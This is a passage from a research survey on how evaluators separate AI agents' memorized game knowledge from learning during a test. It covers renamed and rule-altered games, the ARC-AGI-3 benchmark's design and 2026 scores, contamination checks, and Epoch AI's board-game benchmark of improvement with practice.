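The obvious response is to let the algorithm generate the rules as well. Zhang, Kong and colleagues propose a way of deciding whether it has really done so. For two environments E and E′ they define a distance:

d(E, E′) = the largest value, over ways of playing π, of D( P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′) )

Here z is the record of what an agent observes, does and receives as feedback over a fixed number of steps, P is the probability of each possible record, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If every way of playing gives the same probabilities in both environments, the distance is zero, and the environments count as the same for the agent however much their code differs.

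Recent generators change the rules to different degrees. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) builds on a collection of 118 simple video games written in a special description language, in which algorithms can also write new games and levels. The software translates the rules into plain English and puts them in the prompt, so every model at least starts with the same description. But many of the games imitate existing arcade games, and a model may recognize them. *AutoEnv* (2025) separates each environment into layers for the rules, what the agent can observe and the appearance, so an evaluator can change the rules under one appearance or give the same rules several appearances. *Learn2Play Bench* has 20 hand-designed templates, and for some of them the generator also varies the settings of the hidden rules.

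Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOdyssey*, go furthest in varying the world. They object that NetHack varies its dungeon but keeps a "fixed, public set of entities and mechanics". In their system a language model invents places, objects, characters, recipes and rules, and the software checks the game and repairs faults. Players have to discover some of the rules themselves. In one game enemies hit harder between midnight and one in the morning, which an agent can learn only by noticing when it gets hurt. Before play, the evaluators quiz models about the game's world and discard games the models already seem to know.

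The quiz can directly detect whether a model already knows a game's rules and facts, which a new seed cannot do. It is less likely to detect familiarity with the genre's general conventions. A language model wrote these worlds, and they contain castles, goblins and wooden logs for crafting, so a player who has read about many fantasy games will guess that night is dangerous before the first attack.

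## What happens when a familiar game's names or rules are changed?

What a model has read about how NetHack works still applies in a new dungeon. To find out how much an agent relies on that knowledge, researchers have to change something the model has read about. Surface renaming changes names and descriptions but keeps the underlying structure. A renamed Minecraft might call iron "plim" and a pickaxe a "dorv", but a player would still need a plim dorv to mine diamonds. Evaluators can reword the description of a Kaggle competition in the same way. Rule alteration keeps the names but changes how the game works. For example, mining a diamond might take a golden pickaxe, which would make the advice on the Minecraft wiki wrong.

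A lower score afterwards can have several causes:

drop after renaming = value of the knowledge + cost of the odd vocabulary

drop after rule alteration = value of the knowledge + cost of false beliefs + extra difficulty of the new rules

The value of knowing the game is the effect of K defined earlier. Renaming measures this effect only if the model doesn't recognize the game. If it does, it can still use what it knows, so a small drop in score is weak evidence about how much it relies on memory.

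A test that changes a game's rules doesn't need to hide which game it is, because recognizing Minecraft doesn't help with a recipe that has changed. Recognition may even hurt, because a model that learned the original recipe has to detect that it no longer works and stop using it. A model that had never seen Minecraft would not have this problem. A low score may therefore mean that a model performs poorly without memorized knowledge, or that it relies on that knowledge too heavily.

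### Tic-tac-toe without its name

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* disguised tic-tac-toe in several ways. The mildest version dropped the game's name and replaced X and O with B and W. In another, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that sum to 15 wins. This is the same game because the numbers can be placed on a tic-tac-toe board so that every winning line sums to 15. A harder version added 5 to every number, making the winning sum 30. The last version presented the game as a story about crossing a river in exactly three jumps.

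Nine models played 100 games of each version against a program that never makes a mistake. The researchers counted how often a model chose one of the best available moves, and how often a summary of its reasoning named tic-tac-toe. Six of the nine models appear here:

| Model | Best moves, original | Best moves, sum to 30 | Best moves, river story | Named the game, sum to 30 | Named the game, river story |
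|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 99.5% | 99% | 44% | 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | 96% | 94% | 96% | 28% | 76% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 95% | 99% | 72% | 63% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 96% | 99% | 70% | 26% | 19% |
| GPT-5 nano | 88% | 79% | 84% | 42% | 48% |

Most models played about as well when the game was disguised. The researchers conclude that the remaining mistakes come from poor reasoning during play, not faulty recall. Their best evidence comes from Flash Lite, which named the game in only a quarter of cases when the winning sum was 30 but still played nearly perfectly.

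The river story suggests the opposite. Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 named tic-tac-toe least often there, and their play worsened by far the most. Recognizing the game may have helped the other models, or the story may have confused these two, so that they played badly and also failed to recognize the game. The recognition figures are minimums, since a model can recognize a game without writing its name.

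Play may have changed so little partly because the leading models had almost no room to get worse or better. They also wrote more per move. GPT-5.4, for example, used about 800 tokens (word fragments) per move in the original game and about 3,600 in the river story. In a test with a tight budget, the extra tokens would probably have lowered its score.

The results for Nim were similar. Players take turns removing stones from piles, and in the version tested, whoever takes the last stone loses. The disguised versions replaced the piles with light bulbs to dim, had players add stones up to a target, or presented the game as a story about an escape. The strongest models played perfectly or almost perfectly in every version. When players added stones, GPT-5.4 named Nim in 76% of cases and still made no mistakes. A short calculation on the pile sizes gives the best move, so a model that can do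 this calculation has little need to recognize the game.

### Planning tasks in random strings

Renaming can lower scores more when tasks are harder. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 newly generated planning tasks, such as delivering packages by truck, written in the formal language that planning competitions use. Then they replaced the name of every action, object and relation with a random string. Conventional planning programs ignore names and solve the same number of tasks either way, so the renaming did not make the tasks themselves harder.

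Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks with the normal names and 231 when random strings replaced them. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152, and the older GPT-4.1 fell from 20 to 0. Models seem to be growing less dependent on meaningful names, though GPT-5 still depended on them heavily.

Judging by its written reasoning, Gemini consistently recognized four of the eight kinds of task despite the disguise, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and never recognized the other four. Its total fell by 7 on both groups, from 104 to 97 on the recognized kinds and from 141 to 134 on the unrecognized ones. The drop should have been larger on the unrecognized kinds if Gemini's score had depended on recognition. The equal drops are decent evidence that Gemini was solving the tasks and not recalling them, although even the unrecognized kinds come from a public competition.

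The vocabulary itself probably causes some of the remaining drop. Gemini wrote far more reasoning for the random strings and sometimes hit its length limit. *Lomekwi*'s experiment with random labels had already shown that some labels are easier to keep track of than others. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini solved 60% of one set of disguised planning tasks, and 98% when it first translated the names back into ordinary words. This shows how easily a model can undo a disguise, but not whether the model had been missing readable words or a familiar task, because the translation restored both.

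### Reciting a courtroom script

An evaluator can also ask a model to reproduce material it may have memorized. *lmgame-Bench* includes Ace Attorney, a game in which a defense lawyer must spot contradictions in testimony, and fans have posted transcripts of it online. *lmgame-Bench* asked 11 models to write out the evidence lists and cross-examinations from the first two cases, and measured how closely each answer matched the real script.

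Models that reproduced the script more closely also scored higher in the game, with a correlation of 0.77 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Memorization would produce this correlation, but better models may both remember more and reason better. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced the script about equally well, but o1 scored 26 points in the game and Claude scored 6.

The designers then replaced names with labels such as "Evidence A", paraphrased the background and the key contradictions, told the models to forget what they knew, and required an explicit argument for each action. Across the six models they retested, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.62, although they report that it disappeared. With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a real link. The test also changed several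 things at once, and having to argue carefully might improve a model's play whether or not it remembers the script.

The Super Mario Bros. test left the game unchanged and measured recall instead. Six models had to put ten shuffled frames from the opening of the first level back in order. The best, o3, placed about 31% correctly, against 9% for random guessing. Models that did better at this also tended to rank higher in the benchmark, but again the link was too weak to be significant with six models. A model might also order the frames by noticing that Mario moves to the right, without remembering the level. The models also had to describe the level in words, and their descriptions were less like the real one than a description of the next level was. This is better evidence that they had not memorized the layout.

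### What models believe about Minecraft recipes

Minecraft's crafting recipes are good candidates for rule changes because they form a chain from wood to diamond, in which a player needs each pickaxe to mine the material for the next. If a researcher changes one recipe near the start, a player who keeps using the old one cannot advance along the chain.

Before changing a game's names or rules, it helps to know what models already believe about it. In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) gave models 754 questions on Minecraft recipes, and OpenAI's GPT models did much better than the openly available models of the time. In *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, how to make 75 items. It named the right ingredients for 23% of them, and the right quantities as well for only 8%.

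Newer models can hold false beliefs about the unaltered game too. In *MMG2Skill* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to craft wheat and had hay bales in its inventory, which a player can turn back into wheat. It declared that Minecraft has no recipe for wheat and gave up. (It may also have misread the picture of its inventory, where it reported seeing seeds.)

Sticking with a belief after a failure can be reasonable, because actions also fail for other reasons. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a puzzle game that makes the trade-off exact. An obstacle such as a locked chest blocks the exit, and two tools lie beside it. Normally the usual tool, here the key, works 80% of the time and the other never works. In a changed world the key never works and the other tool does. If a fraction ν of obstacles have changed rules, the probability that this one has changed after k failures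 with the key is

π(k) = ν / ( ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ )

Let π be the probability that the obstacle has changed. With one attempt left, the key succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the other tool with probability π, so switching is better once π exceeds 0.8 / 1.8, or about 0.44. If one obstacle in ten has changed, π is 36% after one failure with the key and 74% after two, so a sensible player switches after two failures. A player who thinks only one obstacle in a thousand has changed should switch after five.

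A model that has read about Minecraft has good reason to think that Minecraft's recipes almost never change. An agent that repeats an old recipe several times may therefore be reasoning well from a false assumption, and telling it that recipes may differ could change the result a lot.

### ADAM and the altered technology tree

Yu and Lu's agent, also called ADAM, learns recipes by experiment. It sees the available actions only as letters. It tries one, records which items it gained and lost, and asks a language model to guess which items the action required. Then it repeats the action without each suspected item in turn. If the action still works without the crafting table, for example, the table is not required.

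They compared ADAM with five other agents in ordinary Minecraft and in a version with altered recipes. All of them used GPT-4 Turbo and had three attempts of at most 200 steps. This table gives the average number of steps for three of the six, with the number of successful attempts:

| Agent | Wooden tool, ordinary | Wooden tool, altered | Diamond, ordinary | Diamond, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
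| ADAM | 23 (3 of 3) | 28 (3 of 3) | 68 (3 of 3) | 109 (2 of 3) |
| Voyager | 8 (3 of 3) | 95 (2 of 3) | 113 (2 of 3) | never |
| ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting | 51 (2 of 3) | 91 (2 of 3) | never | never |

No rival got further than raw iron in the altered game. Three of the five, including ReAct, never made an iron tool in the ordinary game either, so their failure to reach diamonds isn't evidence about the effect of changing the recipes. Voyager's results are more informative. It was the fastest at making simple tools in the ordinary game, presumably because it already knew the recipes, but it needed about twelve times as many steps to make a wooden tool in the altered one.

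Some of Voyager's trouble may have come from the test software. Voyager normally receives messages that list what it is missing, such as seven more iron ingots for a chestplate. Yu and Lu kept these messages in the altered game and acknowledge that the messages might not match the new recipes. If they didn't, the game was giving Voyager the old recipes it already remembered.

ADAM slowed down too, needing 109 steps instead of 68 to get a diamond. It depends much less on remembered recipes, so the altered game may have been harder. Remembered recipes could still have misled it a little, because its language model was still given ordinary item names when guessing. But extra difficulty can't explain most of Voyager's drop, since ADAM needed only about a fifth more steps to get a wooden tool.

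### Knowledge crossed with inference

Yu and Lu also tried to separate knowledge from the ability to infer. They varied knowledge by altering the recipes and by training some models on the recipe quiz, and varied inference by using stronger and weaker models. The task was ADAM's own step of working out an action's requirements from its records, with the experiments as a check. The figures are successes out of 35:

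| Model | Ordinary recipes | Altered recipes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35 | 35 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 32 |
| Llama 2 70B | 23 | 16 |
| Llama 2 70B, trained on the quiz | 27 | 15 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on the quiz | 5 | 0 |

After training on recipes, the larger Llama had four more successes where the recipes were true and one fewer where they were false. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded every time in both cases, and the small Llama did badly despite its training. Yu and Lu conclude that ADAM relies mainly on inference, which is probably right for this step. But the records given to the model already list what the action consumed and produced, so they contain most of the answer. Remembered knowledge would be more useful to an agent deciding what to try next without such records.

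### XENON and the limits of self-correction

Lee and colleagues built an agent called XENON that relies much less on the language model's judgment. The model supplies the initial guesses, and ordinary software revises them. If an action keeps failing for an item, the software stops offering that action for it. Once every action has failed, the software replaces the item's ingredient list with one taken from similarly named items the agent has already made.

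They tested this in a text-only Minecraft where every valid action succeeds, so clumsy movement could not spoil the result. In some runs they replaced ingredients with random ones, and in others they changed the action that produces an item, for example from crafting to smelting. The score is the share of 67 items whose requirements the agent has right after 3,000 steps, averaged over 15 runs. These are the scores under the heaviest alterations:

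| What corrects the beliefs | Ordinary rules | New ingredients | New actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software corrects ingredients and actions | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Model corrects ingredients, software corrects actions | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Software corrects actions only | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Software corrects ingredients, model corrects actions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
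| Nothing corrects either | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The language model was very bad at correcting its beliefs about actions. With new actions it scored 0.12, the same as with no correction of actions. Self-correction worked better for ingredients, raising the score under new rules from 0.13 to 0.30.

In another experiment, the rules changed halfway through a run. The agents were told which seven items had changed, but not how. XENON relearned all seven. The agent whose model corrected itself relearned 80% when only the ingredients had changed, and none when the actions had changed. Part of the difficulty with ingredients may therefore be identifying which items have changed, since the model did fairly well when given that information.

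Lee and colleagues also argue that ADAM had too much help. While learning, the original ADAM started each experiment with a stock of the items it had already found, 32 of each resource by their account, and followed an order of goals that an expert had set. An agent that has to gather its own wood and iron first, and choose what to try, faces a harder problem. (Yu and Lu did make ADAM start with nothing when it had to carry out a task.)

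The XENON paper's comparison with ADAM isn't quite fair either. The paper removed the stock and the expert's ordering, and made its version of ADAM collect eight of every known resource before trying anything new. In one version of Minecraft, the program that moves the character never gathered more than seven units of gold in a session, so this ADAM could not try any new items. XENON also has some help, including a human-written plan for mining a diamond.

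Neither agent's success shows that its language model can correct its own false information. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model inside XENON, presumably contained the same information about recipes at the end of the experiment as at the start, while the software around it kept better records. In the expression for the score, XENON changes H, the scaffold, to compensate for a false K.

### Newer models and fairer alterations

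GPT-4 Turbo and a small Qwen model are poor guides to how the leading models of late 2026 would handle altered recipes. *Learn2Play Bench* is a better guide because it tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and some of its hidden rules deliberately contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. The researchers found from the game logs that Claude Opus 5 and Qwen 3.8 Max revised their ideas about the rules when results contradicted them, whereas weaker models sometimes repeated actions that had stopped working. But the benchmark has no matching version in which hard work leads to promotion, so an evaluator can't compare the two scores to measure how much the false expectation hurt performance.

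A paired design also has to keep the two versions equally hard. *Absurd World* (2026) splits each task into symbols, actions and rules, and changes them separately while holding the task's complexity constant. It tells the model the new rules, so the model doesn't have to discover them and the test measures only whether it can follow an implausible rule. *Code over Words* (2026) does something similar with puzzle levels in which lava is safe to touch.

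In the locked-chest game from *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, the player still has to discover which tool works, because every failure produces the same message, "nothing". To control for the oddness of the tool, the one that works in the changed world is always an ordinary tool that belongs to some obstacle outside the current game. A player with no knowledge of keys and chests would have no reason to prefer either tool, so any preference for the key at the start must come from what the model learned before.

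## How do agents fare in games written to be unknown?

If an evaluator changes Minecraft's recipes, the model still remembers the old ones. With a new game, the model has no old rules to unlearn, and if nobody has ever described the game, a good score on the first attempt cannot come from remembered advice about it. The model can still draw on its experience of other games.

The best-known example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 short games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The foundation's earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, used static puzzles made of colored grids.

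### Games without instructions

An in-house studio built the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) by hand. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The prompt instructs the model to win the game but doesn't include the rules or what counts as winning. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

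The designers allowed only basic assumptions about objects, space, simple physics such as gravity, and things that act with a purpose. The games contain no letters or numbers, no recognizable pictures such as keys or flowers, and no conventions such as green for "go". Each game has a meaningless four-character name, such as ls20, because a descriptive title might reveal the goal.

The designers also wanted the games to differ from each other and from existing video games. By their test, two games were too alike if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions. The paper describes no comparable test for similarity to existing video games, though that similarity matters more for prior knowledge.

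Of the games, 25 are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", and the foundation uses them to test commercial models through the developers' servers. The last 55 are for a Kaggle competition, and very few people have seen them. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics.

### What "humans score 100%" means

The foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to try the games with no instructions and one attempt at each. 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. A game qualified only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished every level.

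ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the human score as 100% when the benchmark launched. That score describes a hypothetical player who finishes every game and is as quick on each level as the median person who completed it. In the public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

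The participants also had prior knowledge. Many had presumably played video games, and the study neither selected for that experience nor excluded people who had it.

### Scoring one level

An agent's score for a level depends on how many actions it needs:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the agent's number of actions, and h is the human baseline, the median number of actions among people who finished the level. Thinking and other internal steps don't count as actions. An unfinished level scores zero, and a cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number, and the overall score is the average of the game scores.

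Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first of seven levels in a game called ka59 in 37 actions and got no further. The model's published score for the game implies a baseline of about 28 actions for that level, so the level score is (28 / 37)², or about 0.57. The levels have weights from 1 to 7, which add up to 28, so the first level counts for 1/28 of the game score. The game score is therefore 0.57 / 28, or about 2%.

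The score squares the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. The designers squared it because they thought half credit was too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person. The test stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, so a finished level earns at least 4%. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 sees no good reason for the square and also objects that the baseline is noisy, since it may be close to the shortest possible solution on one level and far from it on another.

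The formula also makes partial scores hard to interpret. An agent that finishes all seven levels of a game but takes three times as many actions as the baseline on each one scores 11%, almost the same as an agent that matches the baseline on the first two levels and then gets stuck.

ARC Prize found that luck also affected the scores. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution. The baseline was originally the second-best human result, so this kind of bad luck could lower a score considerably. In April the foundation changed the baseline to the median human result.

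### Below one percent

At launch the best model scored 0.26%. The paper's later figure for the best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, is 0.50%, probably because the scoring changed in April. The next models did no better, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%. An agent that finished only the introductory level of every game at a human pace would have scored around 4%, so these models must have rarely finished those levels or finished them very slowly.

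ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces to find out why the models failed. Coding agents compared each run with a written strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings. In the most common failure, the model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In a game called cd82, Opus had learned by its sixth step how to rotate a container and dip it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the target picture.

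Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as the brick-breaking game Breakout and wasted actions testing that idea. False beliefs can therefore hurt play in a new game, as they do in a game with altered recipes, because a model can bring them in from other games. ARC Prize says these analogies "hijacked" the models' choices. That may be too strong, since a model that doesn't understand the game might also reach for the nearest familiar name, and nobody tested how the same models play when discouraged from making such analogies.

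The third failure was winning a level with a wrong idea of how the game worked. Opus finished the first level of ka59 on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered from its mistake.

The two models went wrong in different ways. Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory that was false, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right theory and then kept considering others. (GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the scored runs, so this comparison relies on runs in a special mode that asked it to explain itself.)

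### The rise

The next table shows scores on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's standard scaffold, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The figures come from ARC Prize, including its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*; from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) for July; and from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) for November.

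| Model | When (2026) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.26% |
| GPT-5.5 | before July | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% |

NVIDIA (2026) gives a baseline of about 30% for Claude Opus 5 in August, which fits the same climb.

With a second scaffold, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November. Much of the press coverage compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores used different scaffolds. With the standard scaffold alone, scores still rose from about 8% to 63% between July and September.

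Many newer models still score near the bottom. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Small, released in November, at 2.55% on the games, although it scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% on the games and 78.1% on the puzzles. Some of this gap may come from the scaffold, but it suggests that skill at inferring a rule from given examples does not necessarily carry over to games where the player has to produce the examples.

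### What the rise can and cannot show

No public guide to the hidden games exists, so GPT-6 Astra had never seen one. With the second scaffold and the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It took notes in its own compact shorthand, recording positions, rules and planned moves. This is good evidence that Astra can work out the rules of a small unfamiliar game and act on them. It is less clear why it does this so much better than the spring models.

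Astra may have practiced on similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could do this for the earlier puzzles. A model would generate new puzzles and solve them, a program would check the answers, and the developer would train the model on the successful reasoning, then repeat the process. With millions of puzzles, the training data would cover almost everything that could appear in the hidden test. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. Games are harder to generate and check than puzzles, but *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* showed that developers can already produce thousands of training games with hidden rules. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this practice Astra had.

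The Kaggle competition shows how much preparing for one kind of game can raise scores. Entrants could not see the test games, but they knew the format and could design their systems for it. Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%. It had also won a small trial competition in 2025, which had only three hidden games, with 12.58%.

The released games may have helped too. They show the format, the controls and the designers' habits. ARC Prize has also published 342 human playthroughs of them. It never puts public-game scores on its official leaderboard, and to show why, it released a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones, but the public games are easier by design, so this gap is weak evidence of memorization.

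The semi-private games are not perfectly secret either, because testing a commercial model requires sending them to its developer's servers. The risk of a leak is small, according to the paper, but it has probably grown since March after many rounds of testing.

Keeping better track of the game is another likely cause. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the scaffold kept its reasoning between moves and summarized older material. The model's knowledge had not changed. The official scaffold had discarded the reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Sol's low official score was therefore partly a memory problem. A model that writes better notes, as Astra seems to, can partly make up for this without changes to the scaffold.

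ARC Prize says that a perfect score does not prove general intelligence, but it calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalization. It is planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027.

### Checking that a game is unknown

A model may have read about a game that its designers intended to be new. The simplest check is to give the model the game's name or opening screen and, without letting it play, ask what the rules are and how to win. *AgentOdyssey* used a quiz of this kind to discard games that models already seemed to know.

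However, models will guess some answers correctly, so a fair check needs a comparison, such as the same questions about a game finished last week that no model can have read about. If the model does no better on the older game, it probably has no special knowledge of that game. This is not conclusive, because a model may fail to describe a game in words and still be familiar with its moves.

Models sometimes reveal that they know a benchmark without being asked. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation noticed that the model referred to the number 3 as green and the number 6 as magenta in its reasoning. The benchmark uses those colors for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention colors or the benchmark. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training, though this does not show that it remembered the particular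 puzzles.

An agent's play can also reveal prior knowledge. Someone who meets a game for the first time has to spend some actions finding out what the controls do, so an agent that plays almost perfectly from the moment a new rule appears may have known it already. The number of actions in a perfect playthrough is therefore a useful yardstick. The paper estimates this number for games and attributes the gap between it and the best first attempt by a person to exploration. ARC Prize's analysis compares Astra with the median person, who may waste many moves. Comparing Astra with perfect play on the levels that introduce a new rule would be a better test of whether it had to explore at all.

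### Why novelty wears off

A game is unknown only to a particular model at a particular time. Once the game is public, people write about it, post solutions and publish recordings, and the next model may train on this material. Players had run more than a million games of ARC-AGI-3 by the time ARC Prize analyzed GPT-5.5.

Hiding the games slows this down. ARC Prize says the games "can't be memorized" because its set is hidden. That is true of the individual games as long as they stay hidden, but models can still become familiar with this type of game. ARC-AGI-2 also had hidden puzzles, and the best competition score on them rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The 2025 winner was a small model trained on artificially generated puzzles.

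The foundation published far fewer ARC-AGI-3 games than it kept hidden, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for each hidden one. It also made the hidden games unlike the public ones. Both measures should help for a while, but neither keeps the games unfamiliar to an agent trained on a wide enough range of invented games. The remedy is to keep writing new games, which takes a lot of work. The studio needed 414 candidates and 428 hours of recorded human play to produce 135 games.

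### What a short, closed game leaves out

The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Each game has fixed rules and a definite end, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. This makes the games a good test of whether an agent can discover rules, and removes most of the luck from the environment. But an agent that finishes one has had little opportunity to lose track of a plan, unlike one that runs a vending machine for a simulated year or survives 37,140 turns of NetHack. ARC Prize also acknowledges that its games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

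The games also leave out language and culture, so they don't test most of the knowledge an agent would use at work. If an agent scores low on a real task and high on ARC-AGI-3, that is only weak evidence that it lacks knowledge of the task, because the two tests differ in so many other ways.

ARC-AGI-3 counts only an agent's first encounter with each game. Two agents with the same score might gain very different amounts from a second try, and *Learn2Play Bench* measures that gain.

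## Does the score rise with practice?

An agent's first attempt at a game draws on whatever the model learned in training. If the agent then plays nine more times and keeps notes, that knowledge has already lifted its first score, so a later rise is evidence of learning during the test. An evaluator who measures the rise doesn't have to remove the prior knowledge, which renaming and rule alteration do only imperfectly. The rise is the learning score:

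learning score = average score after practice − average score without practice

Two invented agents, playing a game with 21 objectives, show what the final result hides:

| Agent | Without practice | After practice | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 14 | 10 |

Agents A and B finish with the same score, but only B improved. A may have started ahead because it already knew the game, or because it reads rulebooks carefully and plans well. The first score includes every ability an agent has before it practices.

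A rising score can also mislead. *Learn2Play Bench* points out that when an agent improves on a familiar task, it may have learned a new rule or only recalled something it read in training. A NetHack agent might recall the wiki's warning about rotten food only after rotten food has killed its character. Repeated play is therefore more informative in a game that appears little in models' training data.

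The score without practice can come from the agent's own first games or from a separate run without practice. Using the first games avoids the extra run, but an agent that has been told they don't count may take risks in them, which lowers the early scores and makes the rise look larger.

### An obscure card game

Epoch AI's EBR-bench is a benchmark built on the board game *Earthborne Rangers*, in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives, mostly by playing cards. Epoch AI chose the game because few people have written about it, it needs little spatial reasoning, and mastering it can take dozens of games. One playthrough covers the first five in-game days of a longer campaign and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The score is the number of objectives achieved, out of 21.

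The player builds a 24-card deck before starting. Creatures and obstacles cause "fatigue", which moves cards off the top of the deck. The day ends when the deck runs out, so a careless player has fewer cards and less time to use them.

An agent plays ten times, and its result is the better of the last two playthroughs. It is told this at the start. It has the rulebook, a tool for looking up cards and a folder for notes, but has to discover which objectives earn points. Notes matter because the software replaces older text with a summary whenever the record grows too long, a step called compaction.

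To measure learning, Epoch AI also runs each model for only two playthroughs and tells it to score as high as possible immediately. The learning score is the better score from the long run's last two playthroughs minus the better score from the short run's two. The short run still includes a little practice, because the agent can learn from its first game before playing the second.

### Flat curves, and a guide that helped more once rewritten

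In the first results, which Epoch AI published on July 1, 2026 in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat models from a year earlier, but only because their scores started higher. Gemini rushed through playthroughs 21 to 24 to reach the ones that counted.

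These early measurements used one to three runs per model and averaged the score over the final fifth of the playthroughs, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. The human comparison was a single experienced player who had scored 20.

Fatigue explains much of the gap to that player. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and plays roughly 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 per round and played 7.7 rounds, not far above the 5.3 of a player who moves at random. The agents also experimented very little with decks. The main deck choices give 32 basic types, and the strongest deck may score twice as much as the weakest, yet each model used its most common type in at least half of its practice games.

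If the agents were failing because they took bad notes, better notes should help. Epoch AI gave them a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. The agents achieved between 2 and 3.5 more objectives, which Epoch AI called modest for something close to an answer key. Later in July, Epoch AI rewrote the guide to recommend a specific deck and list the steps to follow, and the guide helped more. The first test had probably understated how much information could help, because the agents could not turn general advice into good moves. However, scoring well by following a list of steps does not show that an agent can play the game without one.

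### Human players and a banned card

Fifteen people played the same version of the game through a text interface between July 15 and August 15. They came from the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks and had varying experience with the game. Epoch AI paid them $30 an hour, with bonuses for scores of 10 and 15. Thirteen of them stayed in the study. The best human score so far is a perfect 21.

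Once people have learned the game, they cannot do a separate run without practice, so their learning scores compare their last two playthroughs with their first two. This may exaggerate the rise, because they knew the first two didn't count. Epoch AI looked through the records and saw nobody deliberately playing badly in early games.

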